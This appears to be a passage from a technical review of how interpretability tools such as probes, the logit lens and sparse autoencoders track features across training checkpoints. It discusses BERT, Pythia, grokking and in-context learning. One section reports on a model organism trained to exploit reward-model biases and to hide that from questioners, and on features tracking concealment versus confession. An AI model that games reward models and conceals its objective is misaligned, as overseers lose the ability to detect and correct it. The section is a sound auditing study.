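The readout can serve as an interpretability tool. In the logit lens method, a researcher multiplies a hidden state by the readout to see which tokens score highest. On an early checkpoint, the researcher must choose between that checkpoint's own readout and the final one, and the final one can be wrong in both directions.

The final readout can credit the early model with too much. In the previous section's example, subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, its advantage at step 1,000 disappeared after rotation. Its accuracy of 0.925 stayed the same when the researchers matched the overall scale instead, and was 0.922 when they matched the length of each row. On other tasks the final readout helped less, or not at all. When asked to complete "84 is greater than" with a smaller number, the step-1,000 model scored 0.601 with its own readout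 and 0.529 with the final one, though on slightly different sets of items.

The final directions still helped locate the information in the early model. He and colleagues found eight features in the crosscoder's version of the final readout that accounted for most of the agreement result. Removing them lowered accuracy from 0.900 to 0.487, while removing eight comparable features left it at 0.931. When they deleted the same eight final directions from the step-1,000 hidden states and scored those states with the step-1,000 readout, accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.500, which is chance. So the early model depended on those directions, even though the final readout gave a misleading figure for how well it could use them.

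A readout can also miss information that is present. The table below compares new probes trained at each checkpoint with the model's own readout and with the best intermediate readout, which is the most accurate readout from any other checkpoint before the last. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best intermediate readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
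|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" → are/is | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-1B, same task | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-1B, "The author that admires the senators" → likes/like | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-6.9B, "Katherine can't help" → herself/himself | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

No intermediate readout could use the difference between singular and plural subjects that the probe found at step 512. He and colleagues left out the final readout, which matters because it was the one that did unusually well at step 1,000. The table therefore shows that readouts can miss available information, but it doesn't directly show that the final readout misses it at step 512.

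In the last row, the refitted probe and the model's own output improved together on "herself" and "himself", so a refitted probe doesn't always detect information before it appears in the output.

For the simplest sentences, the model's own accuracy had risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this series, so a date based on its output would be at most about 500 steps late out of 143,000. That delay hardly matters for studying the second half of training, but it can reverse the apparent order of events in the first thousand steps, when a good deal happens. In sentences with a relative clause, the model's own readout still missed information at the last checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B, where it scored 0.75 and the probe scored 1.00.

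He and colleagues also tested whether the readout's learning speed causes the delay. They trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate or four times it. The slowest readout took until step 2,048 to catch up with a probe, while the others had caught up by step 1,024. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. With one run per setting on very small models, the experiment is weak evidence about the size of the effect elsewhere. But it suggests that a correction worked out for one model's readout can't be applied to another's, because the delay depends on how the model was trained.

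The result also depends on the test text. The step-1,000 readout's 1.50-nat advantage on Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states, mentioned in the previous section, is an average over Wikipedia text in nine languages. English supplied only 2.3% of the predictions, although Pythia's training data is about 97% English. On the English text alone, the step-1,000 readout was 0.726 nats worse than the step-256 one. In every language, some intermediate readout did better than both the step-256 readout and the final one, but the best for English, from step 512, improved on the step-256 readout by only 0.048 nats.

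Relying on a single late checkpoint is also risky because that checkpoint may be unusual. He and colleagues took hidden states from step 47,000 of Pythia-1B and read them with readouts from three later checkpoints. The loss was 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with step 116,000 and 2.95 with step 130,000. If training had stopped at step 116,000, a researcher using the "final" readout would have concluded that the earlier hidden states were far less informative than they were. Also trying a neighbouring checkpoint would have revealed the problem with little extra work.

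### How much do probe directions move?

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) measured how far the directions that probes use move as BERT trains. BERT is an older language model that learns by filling in masked words. They used public checkpoints from five random starting points, running to step 2,000,000, and trained additional early checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they fitted new linear probes for nine tasks, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment.

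A probe for a task with several classes has one direction per class, and these directions span a subspace. The researchers compared subspaces by their principal angles, which are 0° when two subspaces coincide and 90° when they are orthogonal. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when most tasks improved fastest, the subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, they still turned by 5° to 20° between checkpoints. For a single direction, a frozen probe would keep 71% of its signal after a 45° turn and 94% after a 20° turn.

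Part-of-speech probes were within 10% of their final score by around step 10,000, with 99.5% of training still to come, but their subspaces continued to change. The model kept the information but changed how it stored it, which a researcher couldn't tell from the refitted probe's accuracy alone.

These angles compare neighbouring checkpoints, so adding them up doesn't give an early subspace's distance from the final one, because later turns could reverse earlier ones. Some of each angle may also be noise, since two probes trained separately on the same checkpoint may not agree exactly. Still, repeated 45° turns are unlikely to leave the early subspace close to the final one.

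Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also found that information moves between layers. Their probes could draw on all layers and learned how much weight to give each. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the useful information for every task was concentrated in the lower half of the model. It then moved up until around step 10,000. The tasks continued to separate until step 500,000, with topic moving toward lower layers and sentiment toward higher ones. Most dictionaries are fitted at a single layer, so a final dictionary at a high layer may make a concept seem to appear later than it did, because the model first represented it in a lower layer. This would happen even if no direction ever rotated.

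Refitting solves the problem of stale directions but introduces another error, because a new probe can learn to exploit accidents in an untrained network. In BERT's random starting state, probes scored above 60% on parts of speech and on coreference (working out which words refer to the same thing), probably because each word keeps the same random vector wherever it appears and the probe memorizes it. He et al. found the same thing on number comparisons, where probes scored 0.86 to 0.89 on Pythia-6.9B at step 0, before the model had learned to compare numbers.

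The usual remedy is to subtract, or at least report, a probe's score on the untrained model. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues went further and measured the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, including the bits needed to describe the probe itself. A probe that memorizes many unrelated vectors has a long description, so it scores badly even when accurate. They report this total number of bits relative to the untrained model's.

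A frozen final probe tends to give too late a date for when information appears in the model, and a refitted one can give too early a date. Running both gives a range. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, refitting a frozen probe removed about half of its loss, which suggests that the range can be wide even over a short period of training.

### Why do SAEs often transfer between base and chat models?

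However, dictionaries often still work after a developer turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model through further training. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) reports an experiment on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The researchers took SAEs trained on the middle layers of base models and replaced the corresponding chat models' activations with the SAEs' reconstructions of them. For both Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model then predicted text about as well as with an SAE trained on its own activations.

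The test usually cited is the forward one, with an SAE from the earlier model and activations from the later. A history of training needs the reverse, and in Mistral-7B the reverse worked less well:

| Activations from | SAE trained on | Explained variance | Added prediction loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Chat model | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Chat model | Base model | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Base model | Base model | 68.1% | 0.12 |
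| Base model | Chat model | 52.6% | 0.28 |

The base SAE raised the chat model's loss by only 0.02 nats more than the chat model's own SAE did, while the chat SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.16 nats more than the base model's own. One pair of models can't establish a rule, and the asymmetry may be particular to these SAEs. But the later dictionary explained nearly a quarter less of the earlier model's variance than that model's own dictionary did, even though the earlier model was already capable and the further training was modest.

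These figures exclude activations of unusual size, such as those on the token that marks the start of a text. Such activations make up less than 1% of the total, but the transferred SAEs reconstructed them so badly that the errors spread through the rest of the model.

Transfer failed altogether on Gemma v1 2B. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* attributes this to the model's weights, which differ between the base and chat versions far more than is usual for fine-tuned models. That explanation fits the evidence from pretraining. A dictionary transfers when the weights have changed little, and nearly all of the change in pretraining comes after an early checkpoint only a few hundred steps from random weights. Good transfer between base and chat models is therefore a reason to trust a final dictionary on late checkpoints, but it offers little reassurance about early ones.

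Sometimes researchers can repair a failed transfer. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved SAEs between language models of different sizes, whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. They fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) from one model's residual stream to the other's, then used it to convert the SAEs' weights. They concluded that small and large models learn very similar representation spaces.

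A researcher could fit a map from an early checkpoint's activations to the final model's, then apply the final SAE to the result. If the SAE reconstructed the mapped activations much better than the original ones, much of the original mismatch was a change of coordinates. Any remaining reconstruction error would be a better candidate for something the early model had and the final one lacks. But the map wouldn't add missing features to the SAE's dictionary, and a flexible enough map could hide them by mapping a direction the model no longer uses onto one it still uses.

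### What this means for two studies of how features emerge

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained an SAE on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 25 checkpoints, using the hidden state at the end of each of about 26,000 exam questions. The SAE had 512 features, only one of which could be active per question. A language model labeled each feature from the ten questions that activated it most, and the researchers kept a feature if its label predicted its activity on a small test set.

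They report that fewer than 3% of the concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share then rose unevenly. It fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, jumped by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps and exceeded 99% at the end. They interpret this as knowledge accumulating progressively.

Only 211 of the 512 features were ever active while the SAE was being trained, and a feature needs examples that activate it before it can be labeled. Every concept on the list was therefore one that the final model activates, so the curve had to end near 100%, regardless of what the model had lost earlier in training.

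The start of the curve is also hard to interpret. Because the SAE keeps one feature per question, a low share means the same few features came out strongest on nearly every question. The early model may have barely distinguished the questions, or it could equally have distinguished them along directions the final encoder ignores. Sawmya and colleagues rotated the activations into a common orientation when they compared models of different sizes, but describe no such step for checkpoints.

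Even with the rotation, the count of active concepts can depend closely on alignment, as the comparison of model sizes shows. Fewer than 5% of concepts were active in models with up to 160 million parameters, and about 95% were active at 410 million. One measure used to check the rotation also improved sharply from 410 million parameters onward, after scoring as low as 0.34 out of 1 for the smallest model. Larger models may acquire the concepts at that size, which makes the models easier to align, but a tool that starts to work at 410 million parameters would produce much the same jump.

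Their results on layers are stronger evidence that a feature can be present when the SAE doesn't detect it. An SAE fitted to the first layers was very active there, almost inactive through the middle of the network, and partly active again near the end. Later layers receive the text only through the layers below them, so the information must have been somewhere in the middle layers, at the same token or at others, even though the SAE detected almost none of it. Sawmya and colleagues also interpret the result this way, describing the network as temporarily hiding those directions. The same interpretation could apply to early checkpoints, but there they conclude that the knowledge had not yet emerged.

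Sawmya and colleagues also divide subjects into those that appear early and those that appear late. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy had some active features from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business had none until about step 10,000. The split matches the number of features assigned to each subject in their catalogue:

| Subject | Features | Reported onset |
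|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 29 | Early |
| Economics | 25 | Early |
| Physics | 17 | Early |
| Mathematics | 14 | Early |
| Law | 12 | Early |
| Biology | 7 | Late |
| Business | 6 | Late |
| Chemistry | 5 | Late |
| History | 3 | Late |

If a few features are active early largely by chance, a subject with 29 features is much more likely to include one than a subject with three. The three history features are also not very specific to history. They are labeled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", and all three also count toward economics and philosophy. The order in which the model learned these subjects is therefore still unknown.

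The dip at step 30,000 is the most believable part of the curve, because neither survivorship nor a steady turn toward the final directions would produce it. The model changed in some way and then partly changed back. We would need a dictionary fitted at step 20,000 to tell whether it lost concepts or temporarily reoriented them.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these problems by training a separate SAE at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240, of a Japanese and English model with 1.8 billion parameters. Each SAE had 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, and took about an hour to train on two GPUs, so refitting at a few checkpoints doesn't take a great deal of compute for a model of this size.

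Inaba and colleagues sorted features by the texts that activated them most. A feature counted as English or Japanese if at least 90% of those texts were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. Early in training, most features were mixed. By the middle checkpoints, more features belonged to a single language, including one for the English word "known" and one for the Japanese word for "equipment". Later the mixed share rose again. They also sorted 100 features per checkpoint by hand and found that features for single tokens became common before features for broader concepts. They conclude that the model learned each language separately before connecting the two.

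Since each checkpoint has its own dictionary, features that disappeared later could still enter the count. The finished model still has some influence, because the researchers used it to choose the size and sparsity of all six SAEs. Those settings may suit early activations poorly and make early features look less interpretable than they would with other settings. The hand-sorted samples are also small. With 100 features, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

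The "mixed" language category also needs careful reading, because it covers two different kinds of feature. At step 100, mixed features were active on fragments with no evident connection. By the end of training, many were active on text expressing the same idea in both languages, such as definitions of terms. This difference is visible only in the example texts, and from the percentages alone the model would seem to have returned to where it started.

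Inaba and colleagues compare the shares of each type of feature across checkpoints but don't match individual features, so they can't tell whether English features became bilingual or died out while new bilingual features formed. They could still detect the single-language stage. A dictionary fitted at step 988,240 would have listed only the single-language features that lasted to the end.

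## Which features and strategies form during training and later vanish?

A final dictionary can leave something out only if models learn things they later lose. The best evidence that they do comes from small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on artificial tasks, where researchers know which strategies could work and can test for each one. The evidence about individual features is weaker, because several kinds of change can make a feature seem to disappear.

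### Four changes that look like disappearance

Suppose a feature at checkpoint A is active on the names of capital cities, and a researcher can't find it at a later checkpoint B. At least four things could have happened:

- The feature is gone, and the model no longer separates capitals from other words.
- The feature has rotated, so the model still separates capitals, but along a different direction.
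- The feature has split into narrower ones, such as European capitals and Asian capitals, or merged into a broader one, such as all cities.
- The feature persists unused. The model still separates capitals, but its output no longer depends on the distinction. This mostly misleads researchers who judge from the model's behaviour.

A cheap first test is to collect the inputs on which the feature was active at A and train a new probe to pick them out at B. Comparing firing patterns and removing the probe's direction from the activations then narrows things down:

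| What happened | New probe at B | Features active on the same inputs at B | Effect of removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | Fails | None in particular | None |
| Rotated | Succeeds | One, with nearly the same firing pattern | Output changes |
| Split | Succeeds | Several, each active on some of the inputs | Output changes |
| Merged | Does poorly | One, also active on many other inputs | No clean direction to remove |
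| Unused | Succeeds | One, with nearly the same firing pattern | None |

A probe can succeed after a feature splits because it can add the narrower features together. After a merger, a broader feature is still active on every capital, but the model may no longer distinguish capitals from other cities.

These tests can more easily show that a feature has survived than that it has vanished. A probe at one layer misses information that has moved to another. A wider dictionary tends to divide features more finely, so an apparent split may come from the dictionary instead of the model. Removing a direction may have no effect because the model doesn't need it for the test inputs, or because another part of the model compensates.

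Another way to look for rotation is to fine-tune the dictionary as well as the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE fitted before the model's fine-tuning, then fine-tune the SAE to see how its features change. They describe the work as preliminary.

### Quiet features in algorithmic tasks

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms. Five were graph problems, such as breadth-first search, and the others included binary addition and multiplication. On six of the ten, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training compute, then fell quickly.

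Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to look for intermediate results that the standard algorithms compute. These included the carry bit in addition, the queue of points waiting to be explored in breadth-first search, and, in finding the subarray with the largest sum, whether the previous number was negative. They trained probes at every layer and relevant token position, kept the best layer for each position, and compared the results with those from an untrained model. Several intermediate results became readable while the loss was still nearly flat. They call these quiet features.

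The probe's error on many quiet features fell as compute increased, then rose again in the runs with the most compute. Naidu and colleagues interpret this rise as features disappearing after the loss drops, perhaps because the models learn alternative representations, but they did not investigate it.

Each point on the U-shaped curves is a separate model of the same size, trained with a different amount of compute. Within single runs, the paper reports only that quiet features emerge. The curves therefore show that models trained for longer can lack a readable feature that models trained for less time have, but not that any one model gained the feature and then lost it. A dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint would miss that kind of loss.

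Since every model got new probes, rotation can't explain the U. But the feature needn't be gone either. The probes are linear and look for one particular intermediate result, which a model may not need in that form. In binary addition, let xᵢ and yᵢ be the input bits at position i, cᵢ the carry into that position and zᵢ the resulting sum bit. The standard algorithm computes the next carry as

cᵢ₊₁ = majority(xᵢ, yᵢ, cᵢ).

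Once the model has produced zᵢ, it can get the same answer from

cᵢ₊₁ = majority(xᵢ, yᵢ, not zᵢ).

If the two input bits are equal, they decide the majority on their own, and if they differ, cᵢ is the opposite of zᵢ. A model can therefore add perfectly without keeping a separate copy of cᵢ, in which case a probe for cᵢ might fail. Whether the largest runs do this is unknown.

Naidu and colleagues also tested whether models use the quiet features. For a probe with direction w and offset b, they moved each activation x to the nearest point where the probe is undecided:

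x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

As a control, they removed a random direction instead.

| Task and feature | Loss before | Loss without the feature | Loss without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | 0.00000000075 | 0.031 | 0.00000000078 |
| 16-bit addition, first operand | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000085 |
| 32-bit addition, first operand | 0.00000000015 | 0.789 | 0.000035 |
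| 16-bit multiplication, carry | 0.0121 | 0.0662 | 0.0122 |
| Breadth-first search, queue | 0.0011 | 0.128 | 0.0046 |
| Maximum subarray, previous number negative | 0.0046 | 0.0143 | 0.0063 |

In the published version, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call individual quiet features "causally necessary for task performance". That description fits the carry feature well, but not the first-operand feature in 16-bit addition, which made no difference to performance.

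The first column shows that the addition models had almost no loss before the ablation, so they had already solved the task, yet they still depended on the carry direction. If that direction does disappear, it must do so only partly or in even longer runs. Quiet features are good evidence that a model can learn something useful before its loss improves, but weak evidence that models lose what they learned.

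The same kind of plateau may provide a clearer case of temporary structure. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that while shallow transformers are on a plateau in learning algorithmic tasks, the hidden states of different tokens become nearly parallel and the models' outputs tend to be repetitive. A model can hardly solve such a task while its hidden states are so alike, so this collapse presumably ends when the loss falls. We would not expect a dictionary fitted afterwards to represent it.

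### Ridge regression as a temporary strategy

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observed models changing strategy within single training runs in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. The models receive a sequence of up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y = t·x plus noise. The vector t, called the task, has eight numbers and stays the same throughout a sequence. The model must predict each y from the pairs before it, without being given t. During training, t always comes from a fixed set of M tasks.

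At least two strategies work here, and both predict y as t̂·x, where t̂ is an estimate of the task:

- Ridge regression estimates the task from the earlier pairs: t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY. Here X and Y hold the earlier inputs and outputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise.
- The specialised strategy averages the M training tasks: t̂ = w₁t₁ + … + w_M t_M. Each weight is proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is that task's total squared error on the earlier pairs.

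The specialised strategy gives the lowest possible expected error on the training tasks, but it requires the model to memorize them and does worse on new tasks, where ridge regression still works.

To tell the strategies apart, Carroll and colleagues tested each checkpoint on new tasks. When the number of training tasks, M, was between 16 and 128, the error first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose toward that of the specialised strategy. The error began to rise at step 9,200 of 150,000 for M = 64 and at step 14,700 for M = 128. Models with very few training tasks specialised directly, while those with 362 or more approached ridge regression and stayed there.

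As a second measure, they recorded each checkpoint's predictions on 512 sequences from one task that every training set included, and applied PCA to all checkpoints from all runs together. The second component roughly separated the two strategies, even though the fit excluded the ideal strategies. For intermediate M, the models' paths bent toward ridge regression before turning toward the specialised strategy.

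The first two components account for only 27.5% of the variance, and PCA can produce similar bends from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues therefore trust the bend only because the error on new tasks turns at the same time. The error is the stronger evidence, since computing it doesn't require fitting anything to the checkpoints.

Their explanation comes from Bayesian statistics. After n training examples, a solution with loss L has an approximate cost of

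nL + λ log n,

where λ measures the solution's complexity, roughly its effective number of parameters. Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lowest cost. The complexity term matters most when n is small, so a simple but less accurate solution can win at first. Because n grows faster than log n, the more accurate one eventually overtakes it. Ridge regression gives way when

log n / n = (L_ridge − L_special) / (λ_special − λ_ridge).

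Suppose the specialised solution has 0.01 less loss and 20 more units of complexity. The switch then comes after about 19,800 examples, or about 42,600 if the loss difference is halved. Adding training tasks should reduce the loss difference and make memorizing the tasks more complex, so ridge regression should last longer, and it did.

Carroll and colleagues also estimated λ for finished models. For models that specialised, it rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary stage begins to appear. But the estimates levelled off above 32 tasks, which the researchers had not expected. They also used finished models trained on many tasks to stand in for the temporary ridge stage of the others, so the complexity of that stage itself remains less certain.

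The theory describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. The formula implies that ridge regression is always replaced eventually, yet the models trained on 362 or more tasks never stopped using it. More training might have changed this, or the models might have lacked the capacity to memorize so many tasks.

The evidence that behaviour changes is convincing, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model. A specialised model does worse on new tasks where ridge regression would help, so it evidently doesn't switch back to it when needed. Parts of the ridge regression mechanism could still survive, disconnected or reused, and researchers have to examine the weights to find out.

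### In-context learning that fades

Ridge regression on earlier pairs is an example of in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to examples in its input without changing its weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can gain this ability and then lose it while its training loss keeps falling.

Researchers trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image for the model to label. Three of the eight examples showed the same character as the final image, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore copy the label from a matching example or use in-weights learning, which means memorizing each character's label.

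Two tests measured these strategies separately. In one, the characters got random labels of 0 or 1, so memorized labels were useless. In the other, the input contained no matching example, so there was nothing to copy. Performance on the first test rose and then declined, while performance on the second slowly improved.

Earlier experiments with the same settings ended at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, and showed no decline. The 2023 experiments mostly ran for 50 million steps. Which features count as transient therefore depends on when training stops. A dictionary fitted at step 500,000 would be a final dictionary in the earlier experiments but an early one in most of the 2023 experiments.

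A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, at least for as long as the experiments ran. Having more characters to learn slowed it. Making the model wider also slowed it, which suggests that the two strategies compete for space. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models. They note that natural language has many rare items, a property that delayed the decline in their experiments and could explain why nobody had reported it in large models.

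Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a smaller version. Their transformer had two layers, and each sequence had two labelled examples instead of eight. They found that the final strategy was a hybrid of memory and context. The model used memory to choose between the labels in the input, ignoring which image each label was attached to, and almost never succeeded when the correct label was missing.

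The researchers swapped the labels of the two examples to see which strategy was dominant. A model that learns from context gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid strategy gives the label from training. In-context learning dominated early and the hybrid strategy late, with a long period in which both were present. This test alone can't show whether in-context learning persists unused, because a model that has both strategies may use the hybrid one. The test with random labels of 0 and 1 is more informative because the hybrid strategy can't solve it, and performance on that test declined as well.

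The two strategies share parts. In-context learning needs attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in both layers. First-layer heads combine each label with information about the image before it. Second-layer heads find the label that goes with a matching image and copy it to the output. In the hybrid strategy, second-layer heads still find a label and copy it, but first-layer heads mostly attend from each token to itself instead of to the previous one, so the label is no longer combined with information about the image before it.

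Singh and colleagues tested this by swapping weights between checkpoints. When they gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training, the models behaved almost as before, including those that relied on in-context learning. Behaviour differed only at checkpoints from before the second-layer heads had formed. When they fixed the first layer at one checkpoint's weights, later training barely changed the model's behaviour. So the strategy vanished because the first layer changed, while the second layer's part survived and took on a new function.

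A dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint could easily miss this change. If it were fitted to the second layer's output, it would probably work well on earlier checkpoints too, because the heads in that layer copy labels under both strategies. The researcher would see continuity even though the model had changed how it solved the task. A dictionary fitted to the first layer is more likely to show a difference, but it may have no entry for the information that the heads in that layer carried earlier in training.

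The hybrid strategy also helped in-context learning to form. When the researchers trained a new model on data that only in-context learning can solve, it learned very slowly, but it learned quickly if they gave it the final second layer from the original run and held that layer fixed. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from a run whose data allowed only the hybrid strategy. Layers from between about 10 and 32 million training sequences supported in-context learning, but earlier and later ones did not. Anyone who examined only the end of that run would have found the second layer unsuitable for in-context learning and missed the period when it was suitable.

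A small mathematical model reproduces the main pattern. It learns four vectors, a, b, c and d, by minimizing

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

The starred vectors are the correct values. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others, so a strategy works only when all three of its vectors are correct. In-context learning uses a, b and c, and the hybrid strategy uses d, b and c. The vectors b and c correspond to the second layer. The last term penalizes having both a and d, which compete for the first layer.

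In the simulation, a has 20 entries and d has 160, so a is faster to learn and in-context learning appears first. But because μ is above zero, the first bracket cannot reach zero. Only the hybrid strategy can eliminate the loss, so d eventually takes over and the competition term pushes a back to zero.

The model also predicts that if μ is zero, the faster strategy should persist because it has no disadvantage. The researchers guessed that in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of the same character. When they made the matching example identical to the final image, in-context learning persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. So the training data partly determines whether a strategy is transient.

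### A concealment feature after pretraining

All these cases involve small models and artificial tasks. An analysis posted on a forum offers a possible example from fine-tuning a much larger model, though its statistics are weak. It studies a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can practise finding it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained this model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, and to hide that it does so.

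Hoffend, in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, compared three stages of this training. Mid-training used documents describing the biases. Preference training then taught the model to exploit them, and red-team training taught it to resist questioning. At each stage, he ran the model on the same responses, some of which conceal the objective and some of which confess it. He then subtracted a feature's average activation on confessions from its average on concealments. The table adds the same comparison for the model before any of this training:

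| Feature | Before | After mid-training | After preference training | After red-team training (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The difference for feature 33404 peaks after mid-training, falls by about 90% and then partly recovers, ending at about a third of its peak. Hoffend suggests that the early signal may be a crude tendency to hide, which red-team training replaced with more polished deflection.

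The dictionary was fitted to the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, before any of the three stages. It is probably the public SAE that the company Goodfire released for layer 50 of this model. Because the dictionary predates the checkpoints it was applied to, it lists nothing that the later training introduced.

Examining every training stage can still correct a comparison of only the original and final models. For feature 53054, which tends to be active on replies that praise the question and then avoid it, that comparison would suggest that training doubled an existing difference. The intermediate stages show that the difference first vanished. Hoffend describes this feature as first emerging in red-team training, but the value of 0.0200 at the start suggests that it returned.

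Although the dictionary came from the start of training, the choice of features involves some hindsight, because all four already separated concealment from confession in the final model.

The evidence that the model's concealment changed is also weak. Hoffend used tests for independent samples on paired data, and he averaged each response's activations before passing them to the SAE, which normally reads one token at a time. He lists both as limitations. The model also read prewritten responses without the questions that prompted them, so he measured how it processes text about concealment, which may differ from what it does when it conceals something itself.

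The dictionary also cannot establish what happened to feature 33404 after mid-training. The fall could mean that the model lost the feature, changed its direction or split it into several features. Because the table gives only differences, the feature may also have become equally active on both kinds of response. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could take the texts that activated the feature most after mid-training, train a probe to recognize them from the model's activations after preference training, and compare the probe's direction with the feature's. Removing the probe's direction while the model answers questions about its objective would show whether the model still uses that direction.

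## Can a final basis tell apart different routes to the same end?

Two networks can reach the same score by different routes, and a single network can begin to learn one solution but finish training with another. How much of this a final dictionary misses is hard to check in a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the features the model could have learned, but for modular addition that list is known before training starts.

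Modular addition adds two numbers and subtracts P if the total reaches P. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2.

### How a small transformer adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They gave it 30% of the 113 × 113 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network memorized the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs but kept failing on the test pairs. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only around epoch 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

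Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. Take a whole number k and let w = 2πk/113.

- The embedding turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
- The middle layers multiply these values to get the point for the sum, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
- The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
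- The network adds up these scores for a few different values of k.

The number k is the frequency. Since k and 113 − k give the same circle, there are 56 distinct frequencies. Their 56 cosines and 56 sines, plus a constant, can exactly represent any function of one input number. A researcher who tracks all 56 frequencies in the embedding therefore has no reconstruction error that could contain a missed early feature.

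The network needs several frequencies because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over both frequencies is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer.

The finished network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its embedding also contained a sixth, which later parts of the network hardly used. When the researchers removed everything except the five frequencies from the output, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise.

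### Restricted loss and excluded loss

A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that changes gradually before the network's behaviour does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues built two this way: restricted loss, which is the network's loss with only the key frequencies kept in its output, and excluded loss, which is its loss on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed.

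They divided training into three phases. The table also includes their Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, for the strengths of all the frequencies in the weights. It is low when the frequencies are about equally strong and high when a few dominate.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | High | Falls suddenly |
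| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Gini coefficient | Nearly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

On this account, the network first memorizes the training data, then builds the adding mechanism while still relying partly on memorization, and finally weight decay removes the memorized part. Test loss falls only in the last phase because the memorized part interferes with the mechanism until then.

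Restricted loss is a hindsight measure because its five frequencies are taken from the finished network. Its high value in the first phase shows that the network was not yet adding with those five, but we can't tell from it whether the network was using any of the other 51.

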